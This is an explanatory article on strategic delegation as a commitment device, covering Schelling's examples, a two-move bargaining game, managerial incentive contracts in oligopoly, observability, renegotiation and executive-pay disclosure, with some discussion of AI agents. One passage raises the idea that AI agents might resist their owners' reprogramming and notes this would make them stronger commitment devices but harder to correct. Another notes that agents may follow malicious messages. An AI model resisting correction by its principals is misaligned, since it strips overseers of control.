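# Delegating decisions to AI systems as a strategic commitment device

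## What it means to commit by handing over a decision

Strategic delegation means choosing a delegate, or a delegate's instructions, for the effect on rivals. The principal is the party whose interests are at stake, such as an owner, a government or a client, and the delegate is the person or program that decides on the principal's behalf. Most principals want a delegate who will choose as they would, but in strategic delegation the principal wants one who will, in certain situations, do what the principal would refuse to do when the time came. Rivals who know this change their behavior beforehand, which can benefit the principal.

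Economists developed the theory with company managers, central banks and negotiators in mind, but it now also applies to pricing software, AI agents that bargain for their users and automated military retaliation. If a threat in these settings works because nobody can call it off, firms and states have a reason to give up their power to do so. The strength of that reason depends on how the mechanism works and what conditions it requires.

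### Delegates who will do what the principal would not

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). He pointed to extortionists who use thugs and sadists to collect their money, and to governments that conspicuously give authority to a military commander whose motives everybody knows. An extortionist may see no profit in hurting a victim who has already refused to pay, but the victim knows that a sadist will do it anyway. Advocates of giving nuclear weapons to European governments similarly argued that some of those governments might hesitate less than the United States. A firm that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency gains a slightly different advantage, because its debtors can no longer reach it with pleas or threats. Schelling concluded that a rational player may do well to select irrational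 agents.

All these principals deliberately reduce their own options. A commitment limits a party's later choices in order to change what others do. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, as the seller knows. If the buyer just says he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him, since he would rather pay more than lose the house. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, he would rather walk away than pay a higher price, because he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. A seller who sees the bet can accept $16,000 or keep the house.

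The buyer has made a bluff true by damaging his own position. In the essay's words, the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself." Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then saw it constantly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

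A bet is one of several commitment devices. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling distinguished between removing the option of backing down (a driver who is going too fast to stop), making it more painful to back down (a leader who arranges to look like a coward if he does), and delegating the final decision irrevocably to another party with its own motive for going through with it.

### A game with two moves

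A small game is enough to show the steps. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) uses it as a simple model of bargaining. Player 1 picks L or R. Player 2 sees the choice and answers l or r. One can think of L as a stingy offer, R as a generous one, l as a refusal and r as an acceptance.

| Player 1 picks | Player 2 answers | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
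|---|---|---|---|
| L | l | 0 | 0 |
| L | r | 2 | 1 |
| R | l | 0 | 0 |
| R | r | 1 | 2 |

Player 2 would like the generous offer, so she might announce that she will answer L with l. If player 1 believed her, he would pick R, because R would bring him 1 and L would bring him 0. But once he has picked L, she will answer r, which gives her 1 instead of 0. He can work this out in advance, so he picks L and she answers r. The payoffs are 2 for him and 1 for her, or (2,1).

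Game theorists have precise terms for what is wrong with her announcement. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of one strategy for each player, where each strategy is the best available to that player given what the others will do. The game has two Nash equilibrium outcomes. In one, player 2 plans to answer r whatever happens, and player 1 picks L. In the other, she plans to answer L with l and R with r, and he picks R. The second pair of plans may seem odd, but it meets the definition. R is his best choice given her plan, and when he picks it she gets 2, the most the game offers her. Her plan for L doesn't lower her payoff because he never picks L. That plan is an untested threat, since she never has to carry it out if it works.

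In the 1960s, the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard called subgame perfection. It requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Player 2's plan to answer L with l fails, because at that point r is better for her. Only (2,1) meets the standard. Subgame perfection rules out threats that are not credible, which others have no reason to expect a player to carry out. Myerson traces Selten's interest in such problems partly to Schelling, who asked how people bind themselves to threats and promises, a question that earlier theory had assumed away.

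Player 2 can instead hire a delegate before player 1 moves. Under the contract, she pays the delegate a small fee, say 0.1, if play ends in L,l or R,r, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 can read the contract and nobody can change it, so the delegate has what economists call observable instructions. If player 1 picks L, the delegate earns the fee by refusing, so it refuses. If he picks R, the delegate earns the fee by accepting, so it accepts. Player 1 therefore gets 0 from L and 1 from R, and he picks R. The payoffs before the fee change from (2,1) to (1,2), and player 2 keeps 1.9 after paying the delegate.

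Refusing a low offer still loses player 2 money. Delegation changes only who decides and what that person earns by refusing. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, get the same result in a nearly identical game, where the players can split $6 only as $5 and $1 or as $1 and $5. In that game, a visible "tough" contract pays for itself if the total cost of hiring the delegate is below $4, which is how much more the responding player gets in the better deal. The player who makes the offer has no use for a delegate because he already gets the better deal for himself.

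The delegate also has to accept generous offers while refusing ungenerous ones. A delegate who refused every offer would leave player 1 with nothing whichever move he made, so he would have no reason to be generous. This is why Schelling distinguished threats, which fix a response to what the other side does, from plain commitments, which fix a course of action. He also reserved the word "threat" for acts that the threatener would rather not carry out. If player 2 actually preferred l after L, telling player 1 so would only be a warning, and she would need no delegate to make him believe it.

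A threat also carries risk even if it has never been tested, because player 1 may misread the contract or pick L by mistake. Schelling noted that anyone who makes a threat must allow for such errors. If player 1 errs with probability p, player 2 can expect 2(1 − p) − 0.1 with the delegate and 1 without, so the delegate is worth hiring only if p is below 0.45. If a refusal left her with −10 points instead of zero, that limit would fall to 0.075. The worse a refusal would be for the principal, the more confident she needs to be that the rival has understood the threat.

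### Four ways to hand over the move

The contract in the game gives the delegate different incentives from the principal's. The principal does not have to pay to create such incentives. Schelling observed that when settling a car accident out of court, an insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private citizen can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

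A principal can also commit by giving an agent fixed instructions. Schelling's house buyer could be an agent whose board of directors has authorized him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. He may think the limit foolish, but he has no authority to exceed it. Negotiators often cite limited mandates like this. In the two-move game, a messenger with orders to refuse L and accept R would be enough, provided that player 2 could no longer be reached when player 1 chose.

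Choosing a delegate with different preferences makes payment unnecessary, at least in principle. The sadist and the zealous commander are examples. Schelling gave a numerical example in which a player who moves second can expect a payoff of only 1. A bystander prefers one of that player's two moves, whatever the rival does. If the player irrevocably surrenders the move to the bystander, the rival adjusts and the player gets 5. Even if the player has to fund the bystander's stake, the player keeps 3. The danger is that the delegate's preferences may not suit the task, since a delegate who enjoys refusing may refuse too much.

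The remaining possibility is to hand the decision to a program. For the two-move game, it would need two lines, one for L and one for R. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies the general case, in which each player submits a program that the other can read instead of choosing an action directly. Modern AI agents do not fit neatly into this category. An agent built on a language model has written instructions, like the messenger, but training has also given it tendencies that its user did not choose and may not know about.

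### Other reasons to delegate

People mostly delegate for reasons unrelated to threats. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that the need for credible commitments had become the main reason for politicians to hand powers to independent agencies. He says this is missing from the usual explanations, which are that agencies have expertise, spare legislators the work of agreeing on details, and take the blame when things go wrong. Commitment matters to a water or electricity company because it cannot move its network once it is built, and politicians may then be tempted to hold its prices below cost. A company that expects this will invest too little. Politicians can make their promise of fair treatment easier to believe by giving control of prices to a regulator outside the government.

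Theorists isolate the commitment motive by assuming away other reasons to delegate. In Koçkesen and Ok's model, the delegate's work takes no effort and the delegate knows nothing that the principal does not. Outside a model, it helps to ask whether the principal would still want the delegate if rivals could never find out. A firm that buys software because it is cheaper or quicker than its staff would still want it, but a player who hires someone to refuse bad offers generally would not want the delegate if the arrangement stayed secret.

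The distinction matters most for the override, the principal's power to stop, change or replace the delegate's decision. A principal who delegates for skill or cost can keep an override and use it when the delegate makes a mistake. But when the purpose is commitment, an override gives the principal back the choice she needed to give up. If player 2 can step in after L and accept the offer herself, she will, so player 1 will pick L. When a principal delegates for speed and the system acts before anyone can react, there is in practice no override, whether or not the principal meant to commit.

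### What the mechanism needs

Strategic delegation works only if the rival knows about it, the principal cannot easily undo it, and the delegate does as instructed. Software could make each of these conditions easier or harder to meet.

The first requirement is that the other side knows about the threat, because a hidden threat can be worse than none. If player 1 assumes that player 2 will accept a stingy offer, he picks L, the delegate refuses, and both players get nothing. Schelling called a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Koçkesen and Ok point out that almost all applications of the theory assume outsiders can see the contracts, but in most real transactions they cannot. Code might help, since a rival can in principle read it. However, *Conditional Recall* (2025) cautions that inspection may be incomplete and that an owner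 can modify a program afterwards. Current disclosure standards also fall well short of what the theory requires. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide a card with details such as its provider, version and capabilities. Ao and Wu (2026) note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that the card does not certify any limits on the agent's behavior.

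Once player 1 has picked L, player 2 and her delegate both have a reason to cancel their contract, because accepting the offer creates a point for them to share. Economists call this renegotiation, and a rival who foresees it will ignore the threat. The house buyer has a similar weakness, since the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Software looks worse than a human delegate in this respect if its owner can rewrite it in minutes at no cost. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that people will try to reprogram their agents' preferences, and asks whether the agents will allow it. Resisting would make an agent a better commitment device but also harder to correct.

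A two-line program easily meets the condition of obedience, since it will refuse L every time, but an AI agent that works from written instructions is less reliable. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, stress that text alone cannot make an agent comply, because the agent may make mistakes, follow a malicious message it encounters, or serve someone else's interests. The last is a real risk when a platform runs the agent for its users. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) allows that such an agent may answer to the platform, and treats certifying its loyalty as an unsolved problem.

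Ciliberto and colleagues propose a design that bears on all three conditions. Two parties sign a contract in a formal language, and the agent can then act only through a program called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails. Both parties can verify beforehand which version of the Airlock is running, and neither has to trust the agent. The Airlock can also hold a payment and release it once the agent proves that the work is complete, so the client cannot back out of paying. However, the design is meant for agreements, and the target of a threat has usually not signed one. A rival in player 1's position would need its own way to check what was running and some assurance that player 2 could not switch it off. Such strict enforcement also makes drafting errors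 more harmful because, as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot fix a contract whose terms are wrong.

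## Managers paid to pursue something other than profit

Economists built the first models of strategic delegation between competing firms in the 1980s. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, started from Schelling's remark about thugs and sadists and argued that when firms' profits depend on one another's actions, the firms that aim for maximum profit do not necessarily earn the most. For example, suppose a monopolist would make more money by sharing its market with a new entrant than by fighting. The entrant will stay out if it knows that the monopolist's managers would fight anyway.

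Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987) and Sklivas (*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, 1987) independently studied what happens when every owner in a market can hire a manager and choose the manager's goal. They found that owners who want only profit will usually tell their managers to pursue something else. Whether this helps the owners depends on how the firms compete.

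### Contracts first, competition second

The model has two firms, each with an owner and a manager. In the first stage, both owners write their managers' contracts at the same time. In the second, the managers see both contracts, learn the state of demand and costs, and decide how much to produce or what price to charge. The owners later see only profits and sales (meaning revenue), so they can base pay only on those two figures. Each manager tries to maximize

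O = a × profit + (1 − a) × sales

The owner chooses a. If a is 1, the manager cares only about profit, and if it is 0, he cares only about sales. Profit is sales minus cost, so O is sales minus a × cost. A manager with a = 0.7 and a unit cost of $40 behaves like a profit-maximizer whose unit cost is $28. Because he ignores part of the cost, he wants to sell more. If a is above 1, he gives cost extra weight and wants to sell less.

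The owner can change *a* without raising the wage bill by adjusting the manager's fixed salary so that his total pay matches what he could earn elsewhere.

### When firms compete in quantities

In the Cournot model, the standard model of quantity competition, each firm decides how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. A profit-maximizing manager produces 30 units minus half of what he expects his rival to produce. If both managers do this, each firm produces 20 units, the price is 60 and each firm earns 400.

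If owner 1 sets a = 0.625 while owner 2 still asks for profit alone, manager 1 treats the unit cost as 25, so he wants to produce more for any given rival output. Manager 2 sees the contract, expects the extra output and cuts back. Manager 1 produces 30 units and manager 2 produces 15, with a price of 55. Firm 1 earns 450 and firm 2 earns 225.

Firm 1 gains only because its rival produces less. If manager 2 had not seen the contract and had kept producing 20, manager 1 would have produced 27.5, and firm 1 would have earned about 344, which is less than it made without the contract. With a visible contract, owner 1 gets the profit of a Stackelberg leader, a firm that chooses its output before its rival does.

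But owner 2 can use the same device. When each owner makes the best reply to the other's contract, both set a = 0.7. Both managers then treat the unit cost as 28 and produce 24 units, the price falls to 52, and each firm earns only 288. The table gives the profits if each owner can choose only a = 1 or a = 0.7.

| Owner 1 sets | Owner 2 sets | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | a = 1 | 400 | 400 |
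| a = 0.7 | a = 1 | 448 | 256 |
| a = 1 | a = 0.7 | 256 | 448 |
| a = 0.7 | a = 0.7 | 288 | 288 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns more with a = 0.7 whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither chose it. If only one owner returned to a profit-only contract, her profit would fall further, from 288 to 256.

Customers benefit from the owners' dilemma. They buy 48 units at 52 instead of 40 units at 60, which raises their surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, from 800 to 1,152. That gain of 352 exceeds the owners' combined loss of 224. Fershtman and Judd found a second benefit when one firm is more efficient, because delegation moves production toward that firm. If the unit costs were 30 and 40, for example, the more efficient firm's share of output would rise from 62% to 69%.

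The incentive to distort contracts is strongest in markets with a few firms. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants a manager who maximizes profit. In a market with very many firms, one contract has little effect on what the others do. With the example's demand and cost, a would be 0.7 with two or three firms, about 0.87 with ten and 0.985 with a hundred.

### When firms compete in prices

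Suppose instead that the firms sell similar but not identical products and choose their prices. Production costs nothing, and each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. Profit-maximizing managers would each charge 1.00, sell 0.75 units and earn 0.75.

Fershtman and Judd's contract has no effect here, because any multiple of a zero cost is still zero. Vickers's version does work. As Fanti, Gori and Sodini explain in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, it rewards the manager for profit and adds a bonus, which can be negative, for each unit sold. A negative bonus makes the manager act as if each unit had a cost.

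If owner 1 alone makes her manager treat each unit as costing about 0.25, he raises his price to 1.14. The rival's manager faces less competition and raises his own price to 1.05. Owner 1 earns slightly more than before, 0.76, while the rival owner earns 0.82 without changing her manager's contract. When both owners choose their best contracts, each manager treats a unit as costing about 0.27. Both prices rise to 1.20 and both profits to 0.84. Neither owner gains by returning alone to a profit-only contract, since she would then earn 0.83.

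So the owners face no dilemma in this market, and their gain comes at customers' expense. Consumer surplus falls by 0.29, while the two firms together gain 0.18. Fershtman and Judd write that delegation "pushes the price toward the monopolistic price", which is 2.00 in this example. When production does have a cost, their own contract gives the same result with *a* greater than 1. Sklivas likewise concluded that delegation brings quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

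### Why the direction reverses

Each owner wants her manager to behave in a way that leads the rival to react in her favor. In the quantity example, a rival who expects the firm to produce more will produce less. Economists call the firms' choices strategic substitutes when a rival responds to more aggression by backing off. The owner then wants a tougher manager, one who does more to reduce the rival's profit. In the price example, a rival who expects a lower price cuts his own price too. These choices are strategic complements because the rival responds in kind, so the owner wants a softer manager.

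The effect of hiring such managers depends on how firms react to each other's choices, not on whether they set prices or quantities. Miller and Pazgal (2002), in *Relative Performance as a Strategic Commitment Mechanism*, compared both kinds of competition for rival products and for products that people use together, such as printers and ink. When the firms' choices were strategic substitutes, owners chose tougher managers and lost profit. When they were strategic complements, owners chose softer managers and gained profit. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, found a similar split in how fast firms want their pricing software to learn. Firms always want faster learning under substitutes, but may prefer slow learning under complements.

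When firms sell rival products, tougher managers lower prices, which helps customers and hurts owners, while softer managers do the opposite. When people use the products together, owners and customers gain or lose together. A printer maker can hurt an ink maker by raising the price of printers, because people then buy less ink. If both firms set prices, their choices are strategic substitutes, and tougher managers lead to higher prices and lower profits, so delegation harms both owners and customers. If the firms set quantities instead, delegation benefits both groups.

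### When owners do not know the costs

Owners write contracts before they know what market their managers will face. In the quantity model, uncertainty about the level of demand doesn't change a, which depends only on the average, but uncertainty about costs does. Fershtman and Judd's formula gives a = 0.7 when the unit cost is certain to be 40. If 40 is only the average, with a standard deviation of 10, the managers' goals are closer to pure profit, with a rising to about 0.74 when the two firms' costs are unrelated and to 0.73 when they move together.

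The reason is that no single value of a suits every cost. If both owners knew that the cost would be 30, each would want her manager to treat it as 16, and if they knew it would be 50, as 40. A contract with a = 0.73 makes him treat these costs as about 22 and 36.5. He therefore produces too little when costs are low and too much when they are high, which is when extra output earns least. The more costs vary, the more expensive these mistakes become.

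### Paying managers to beat the rival

Owners can also reward managers for their performance relative to the rival. In Miller and Pazgal's 2002 model, a manager maximizes his own firm's profit minus some fraction of the rival's. The owner can write this objective into a contract or hire a naturally competitive manager.

In the quantity example, a manager who cares only about the difference between the two firms' profits produces 30 units against a profit-maximizing rival, who produces 15. His firm earns 450, the same as with the best sales contract. But if both owners hire such managers, each firm produces 30 units, the price falls to the unit cost of 40, and neither firm makes any profit.

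In the balanced equilibrium, each manager subtracts a third of the rival's profit from his own. Each firm then produces 22.5 units and earns 337.5, compared with 288 under sales contracts. The owners do better because these managers give up less output when they expect the rival to produce more. A manager with a sales contract cuts his output by half a unit for each extra unit he expects from the rival, but one who also wants to hold down the rival's profit cuts it by only a third of a unit. Each owner therefore gains less from making her own manager aggressive. There are also other equilibria. Total output is 45 units in all of them, but the split can be anything from 30 and 15 to 15 and 30, so the model does not determine which firm will lead.

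In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, Miller and Pazgal (2001) found that contracts based on relative performance remove the difference between price and quantity competition. The table below shows the price each firm would charge in the earlier price example, depending on the contracts and on what the managers choose.

| Managers' contracts | Managers choose prices | Managers choose quantities |
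|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Profit plus or minus an amount per unit | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Profit plus or minus a share of the rival's profit | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Managers who set prices count half of the rival's profit as a gain, while managers who set quantities count a quarter of it as a loss, and the final price is the same in both cases. Sales contracts cannot achieve this, because they make a manager produce or charge more whatever the rival does, while a weight on the rival's profit changes how strongly he responds to the rival.

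A contract that raises a manager's pay when a rival's profit rises looks much like collusion. Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, showed that price-setting firms can use such contracts to reach profits that would otherwise require a tacit agreement, which only sufficiently patient firms can sustain. They want antitrust authorities to look out for these contracts. They also cite a 1999 study by Aggarwal and Samwick, which found that American executives' pay tended to rise with rivals' profits as well as their own firms' profits. Delbono and Lambertini note that this was true even in industries where the theory predicts the opposite. They see a possible sign of collusion, but pay could also track rivals' profits because a whole industry had a good year. The finding does not show that owners chose the contracts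 to influence their competitors.

### The result depends on which contracts are possible

The quantity model assumes that owners reward profit and sales. If owners could order their managers to produce a fixed amount, and nothing about the market was uncertain, the dilemma could disappear. Suppose both owners order exactly 20 units. A manager with such an order will not cut output in response to an aggressive rival, so the other owner gains nothing by hiring an aggressive manager. Both firms earn 400. Fershtman and Judd acknowledged this objection and thought that owners who had the choice would probably settle on these orders rather than on contracts that leave each with 288.

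Fershtman and Judd answered that real markets are uncertain. An order to produce 20 units works poorly if demand doubles, so owners want managers who can adapt. But a manager who can adapt to the market will also adapt to the rival's contract, which gives the rival's owner a reason to distort that contract. The objection is weaker in the price model, where incentive contracts make both owners richer, so Fershtman and Judd suggested that their theory might be more relevant to firms that compete on price with differentiated products.

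Another assumption is that owners dictate the terms. Fanti and colleagues let managers bargain over their bonuses, and find that owners may do best by avoiding sales bonuses altogether under either kind of competition, depending on how much power the managers have and how similar the products are. In the experiment behind *Managerial compensation contracts in quantity-setting duopoly*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues offered both types of contract, and participants chose contracts based on relative performance more often than those based on a mix of profit and revenue.

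Richer contracts create a deeper problem for the theory. Miller and Pazgal's 2001 paper proves that when owners can control both how much a manager produces in general and how strongly he responds to his rival, any positive prices and quantities consistent with demand can be an equilibrium.

In the quantity example, suppose manager 2's contract leads him to produce 4 units plus three-quarters of whatever firm 1 produces. Owner 1 then knows that her rival will respond to any expansion by producing more, so her best choice is 16 units. If she gives her own manager the same rule, each firm produces 16 units and earns 448, almost as much as if they shared a monopoly. Neither firm expands, so the threat to match three-quarters of any expansion is never tested. If each manager's rule is instead to produce 52 units minus six-sevenths of the rival's output, each firm produces 28 units and earns only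 112.

Miller and Pazgal concede that some of the contracts needed for such outcomes would be unreasonable. Ruling those out narrows the range of predictions, but the predictions then depend on which contracts one counts as unreasonable.

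## Whether the rival can see the instructions, and whether they can be changed

The managers in these models could read each other's contracts, and the owners could not rewrite them once competition began. The two-move game shows that the effect of delegation depends heavily on each assumption. Player 1 makes a stingy offer (L) or a generous one (R), and player 2 or her delegate refuses (l) or accepts (r). Without a delegate, the payoffs are (2,1), with player 1's listed first, but player 2 would prefer (1,2). Gerratana and Koçkesen work out how a delegate can help her under different assumptions.

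| The delegate's contract | Possible payoffs |
|---|---|
| Visible and fixed | (1,2) |
| Secret and fixed | (2,1) or (1,2) |
| Renegotiable, and player 2 sees player 1's move | (2,1) |
| Secret and renegotiable, but player 2 does not see player 1's move | (2,1) or (1,2) |

### When the rival cannot read the contract

Suppose player 1 knows that he faces a delegate but cannot read its contract. If he expects the delegate to refuse stingy offers, he picks R and the delegate accepts. Player 2 then has no reason to write a softer contract, because the clause about L never applies. If player 1 instead expects the delegate to accept everything, he picks L. A tough contract would then leave player 2 with nothing, so she writes a soft one. Whichever expectation player 1 holds turns out to be correct, and player 2 cannot change it by rewriting a contract that he doesn't see.

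Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that secret contracts cannot in general serve as commitments, in the sense that a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with and without delegates. The two-move game has two such outcomes without delegates, and secret contracts leave both in place. The last section's quantity example has only one, so with secret contracts each firm would produce 20 units and earn 400, which is better for the owners than the 288 they get with visible contracts. In the price example, secret contracts would leave the owners worse off, with 0.75 instead of 0.84.

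Katz's result requires everyone to know that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, a contract that the principal writes only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent. For example, an airline might pay its managers partly on revenue to protect them from swings in fuel prices. A competitor that knows the managers need this protection can guess that they will pay less attention to costs and fly more, even if it never sees their contracts.

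Katz's principals also cannot choose to play for themselves. Koçkesen and Ok add this choice and let player 1 see whether he faces player 2 or a delegate, but not the contract's terms. In their game of splitting $6, player 1 gets $5 from a stingy offer if the delegate is weak and nothing if the delegate is tough, while a generous offer gets him $1 either way. He should therefore be generous if he thinks the delegate is at least 80% likely to be tough.

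In one kind of equilibrium, player 2 hires nobody because player 1 would probably take any delegate for a weak one. Koçkesen and Ok find this belief unreasonable. A weak delegate would do exactly what player 2 would do herself, so she would have no reason to pay for one. If player 1 considers this, he will conclude that any delegate she hires is tough. Koçkesen and Ok prove a similar result for a large class of games, as long as delegates are cheap enough and nobody can renegotiate the contract.

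This inference works only if the principal had no other reason to delegate. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, doubts that it applies to large listed companies, whose owners are unlikely to employ executives for strategic reasons. The same doubt applies to AI agents, since a person who uses one to save time reveals little about its instructions. Player 1 also has to know that the delegate is actually making the decision. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants could let a third party decide how to split a sum of money, but the person who received the offer could not check who had decided. A significant number decided themselves and claimed to have delegated.

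### When the rival sees something, but not everything

Between full disclosure and secrecy, the rival may have some chance of learning what the contract says. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) shows that delegation can benefit the principal even when the rival does not observe it. This depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the rival is to observe the arrangement.

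In the two-move game, suppose player 1 can read the delegate's contract with probability q and picks L whenever he cannot. A tough contract with a fee of 0.1 would then bring player 2 an average of 2q − 0.1, compared with 1 if she played for herself, so she will write it if q is above 0.55. Player 1 can work this out, so he should expect a tough contract and pick R even when he cannot read it. A slightly better than even chance of inspection can therefore be as effective as certain disclosure.

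Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight errors in what the rival observes can eliminate the advantage of committing first. In the quantity example, owner 1 gained by making her manager treat a unit cost of 40 as 25, after which the firms produced 30 and 15 units. Suppose manager 2 is certain that she has chosen this contract, but the report he receives about it is occasionally wrong. If it shows an ordinary profit-only contract, he will assume it is mistaken and still produce 15 units. Owner 1 can then switch to a profit-only contract without affecting his output. Her manager will produce 22.5 units, and her profit will rise from 450 to about 506. Manager 2 should foresee this, so he cannot be certain that she chose the first contract. If nobody randomizes, the only equilibrium is the original one, where both firms produce 20 units.

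Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomization. If owner 1 sometimes chooses the other contract, manager 2 has a reason to respond to the report. They show that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with this kind of randomization, and that its outcome is close to the full first-mover outcome when the noise is small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the defense to games with more players. They show that, except in special cases, a game with a little noise has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise.

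These proofs do not show which equilibrium people would reach. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2000) modeled players who adapt over time and found that they often end up in the equilibrium without the advantage. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment in which people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality. Once these players had gained experience, however, their behavior did not support Bagwell's prediction.

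Noise is less of a problem for an untested threat. If player 1 expects a tough contract and ignores any report to the contrary, player 2 gains nothing by softening it, because player 1 picks R and she gets 2 either way. Owner 1 is in a weaker position because her manager has to produce the extra output. Once manager 2 has settled on 15 units, owner 1 would rather produce less than 30, so she is always tempted to cheat.

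### What companies did when they had to disclose executive pay

A change in American law let economists test whether visibility matters in practice. Listed companies had long reported how much they paid their top executives, but few explained which targets the pay depended on. In 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, began requiring them to disclose those targets. The theory predicts that a company would then tie its chief executive's pay to revenue, but only if its competitors would back off in response and it was big enough to influence them. *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021) found that large firms that compete on quantity did add revenue-based pay.

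Bloomfield's 2018 version covered 866 firms from 2002 to 2009 and recorded whether any of the chief executive's pay depended on sales. In industries where firms' choices appeared to be strategic substitutes, about 15% of firms used sales-based pay before the rule, whether their market shares were large or small. In 2006, 21% of firms with above-median market shares used it, compared with 14% of the others.

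The timing also fits. Firms whose financial year ended in December had to comply for 2006, and most others for 2007. Among the influential firms, revenue-based pay became 10 percentage points more common in the December group in 2006, but did not change in the other group until a year later, when it rose by about 12 points. Bloomfield found no such pattern in industries where choices appeared to be strategic complements. Influential quantity competitors also did not change their use of earnings or cash flow targets in the same way, which they might have done if the rule had simply led boards to rethink executive pay.

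Competitors seem to have noticed the disclosures. When a firm's rivals made greater use of disclosed revenue-based pay, its own production costs were lower, by 2.6% for a typical (one standard deviation) difference. There was no such relationship for pay that the rivals did not yet have to disclose. Bloomfield also reports in the 2021 article that the change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower profit margins. The quantity model predicts the same when every owner uses a visible sales contract.

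This is unusually direct evidence for strategic delegation, but it has weaknesses. An industry's choices are notoriously hard to classify as substitutes or complements, although Bloomfield got similar results with three different measures. The data show whether a chief executive had revenue-based pay but not how much weight it carried. Firms with December year-ends also differ from other firms and might have reacted differently to another event in 2006. Bloomfield treats the findings on production as only suggestive.

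The rule may also have made contracts harder to change. Companies could already publish their pay plans voluntarily, but they routinely departed from them. After 2006 they had to explain such departures, and a pay consultant told Bloomfield that this made boards more reluctant to depart from their plans. This may explain the companies' response as much as the greater visibility of the contracts does.

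### When the contract can change after the rival has moved

If player 2 and her delegate can renegotiate after seeing player 1 pick L, they will agree to accept his offer. So player 1 picks L whether or not he could read the original contract.

The threat can survive if player 2 does not see what player 1 did. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) points out that this is common. A seller may know whether an agent sold an item but not at what price, and a government may know how much its own firm produced but not how much a foreign competitor did. Player 2 can then base the contract only on the delegate's answer. In the paper's example, the delegate collects player 2's payoff from the game and pays her 2 if it accepts the offer or 0.5 if it refuses. This leaves the delegate with the following amounts.

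| Player 1 picks | Delegate refuses | Delegate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| L | −0.5 | −1 |
| R | −0.5 | 0 |

The delegate therefore refuses L and accepts R. Player 1 picks R, the delegate breaks even, and player 2 receives 2.

If player 1 picks L anyway, the delegate would like to accept the offer and pay player 2, say, 1 instead of 2. It would break even instead of losing 0.5, and she would get 1 instead of 0.5. But she has only the delegate's word that player 1 picked L. If he actually picked R, the old contract will bring her 2, and the delegate would gain by paying her only 1. Any reduced payment that would help the delegate after L would also help it after R, so she can't tell from the delegate's request which one player 1 picked. She turns it down, and the delegate refuses player 1's offer.

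The arrangement depends on player 2 never finding out what player 1 did. Gerratana and Koçkesen note that the threat fails if someone can verify player 1's move later, even if player 2 cannot see it at the time. The delegate could then offer player 2 a payment of 1 if player 1 turns out to have picked L and a payment of 2 if he picked R, and she could safely agree.

Even complete ignorance does not protect every threat. Gerratana and Koçkesen compare the bargaining game with a version of the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different plans. The payoffs are (2,1) if player 1 picks L and the answer is l, (1,2) if he picks R and the answer is r, and zero for both otherwise. Player 2 would like a delegate who always answers r, since player 1 would then pick R. A visible, fixed contract again gets her the outcome she prefers.

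Now suppose the contract can be renegotiated and player 2 cannot see player 1's move. To keep the whole gain from (1,2), she charges the delegate 2 for answering r. After L, the delegate could collect 1 by answering l, so she must charge at least 3 for l to deter it. If player 1 does pick L, the delegate faces a loss of 2, so it can offer to pay her 2.5 whichever answer it gives. She should accept even though she doesn't know player 1's move, because 2.5 is more than the 2 she expects under the old contract. The delegate then answers l and loses only 1.5. Player 1 foresees this and picks L, so the payoffs return to (2,1).

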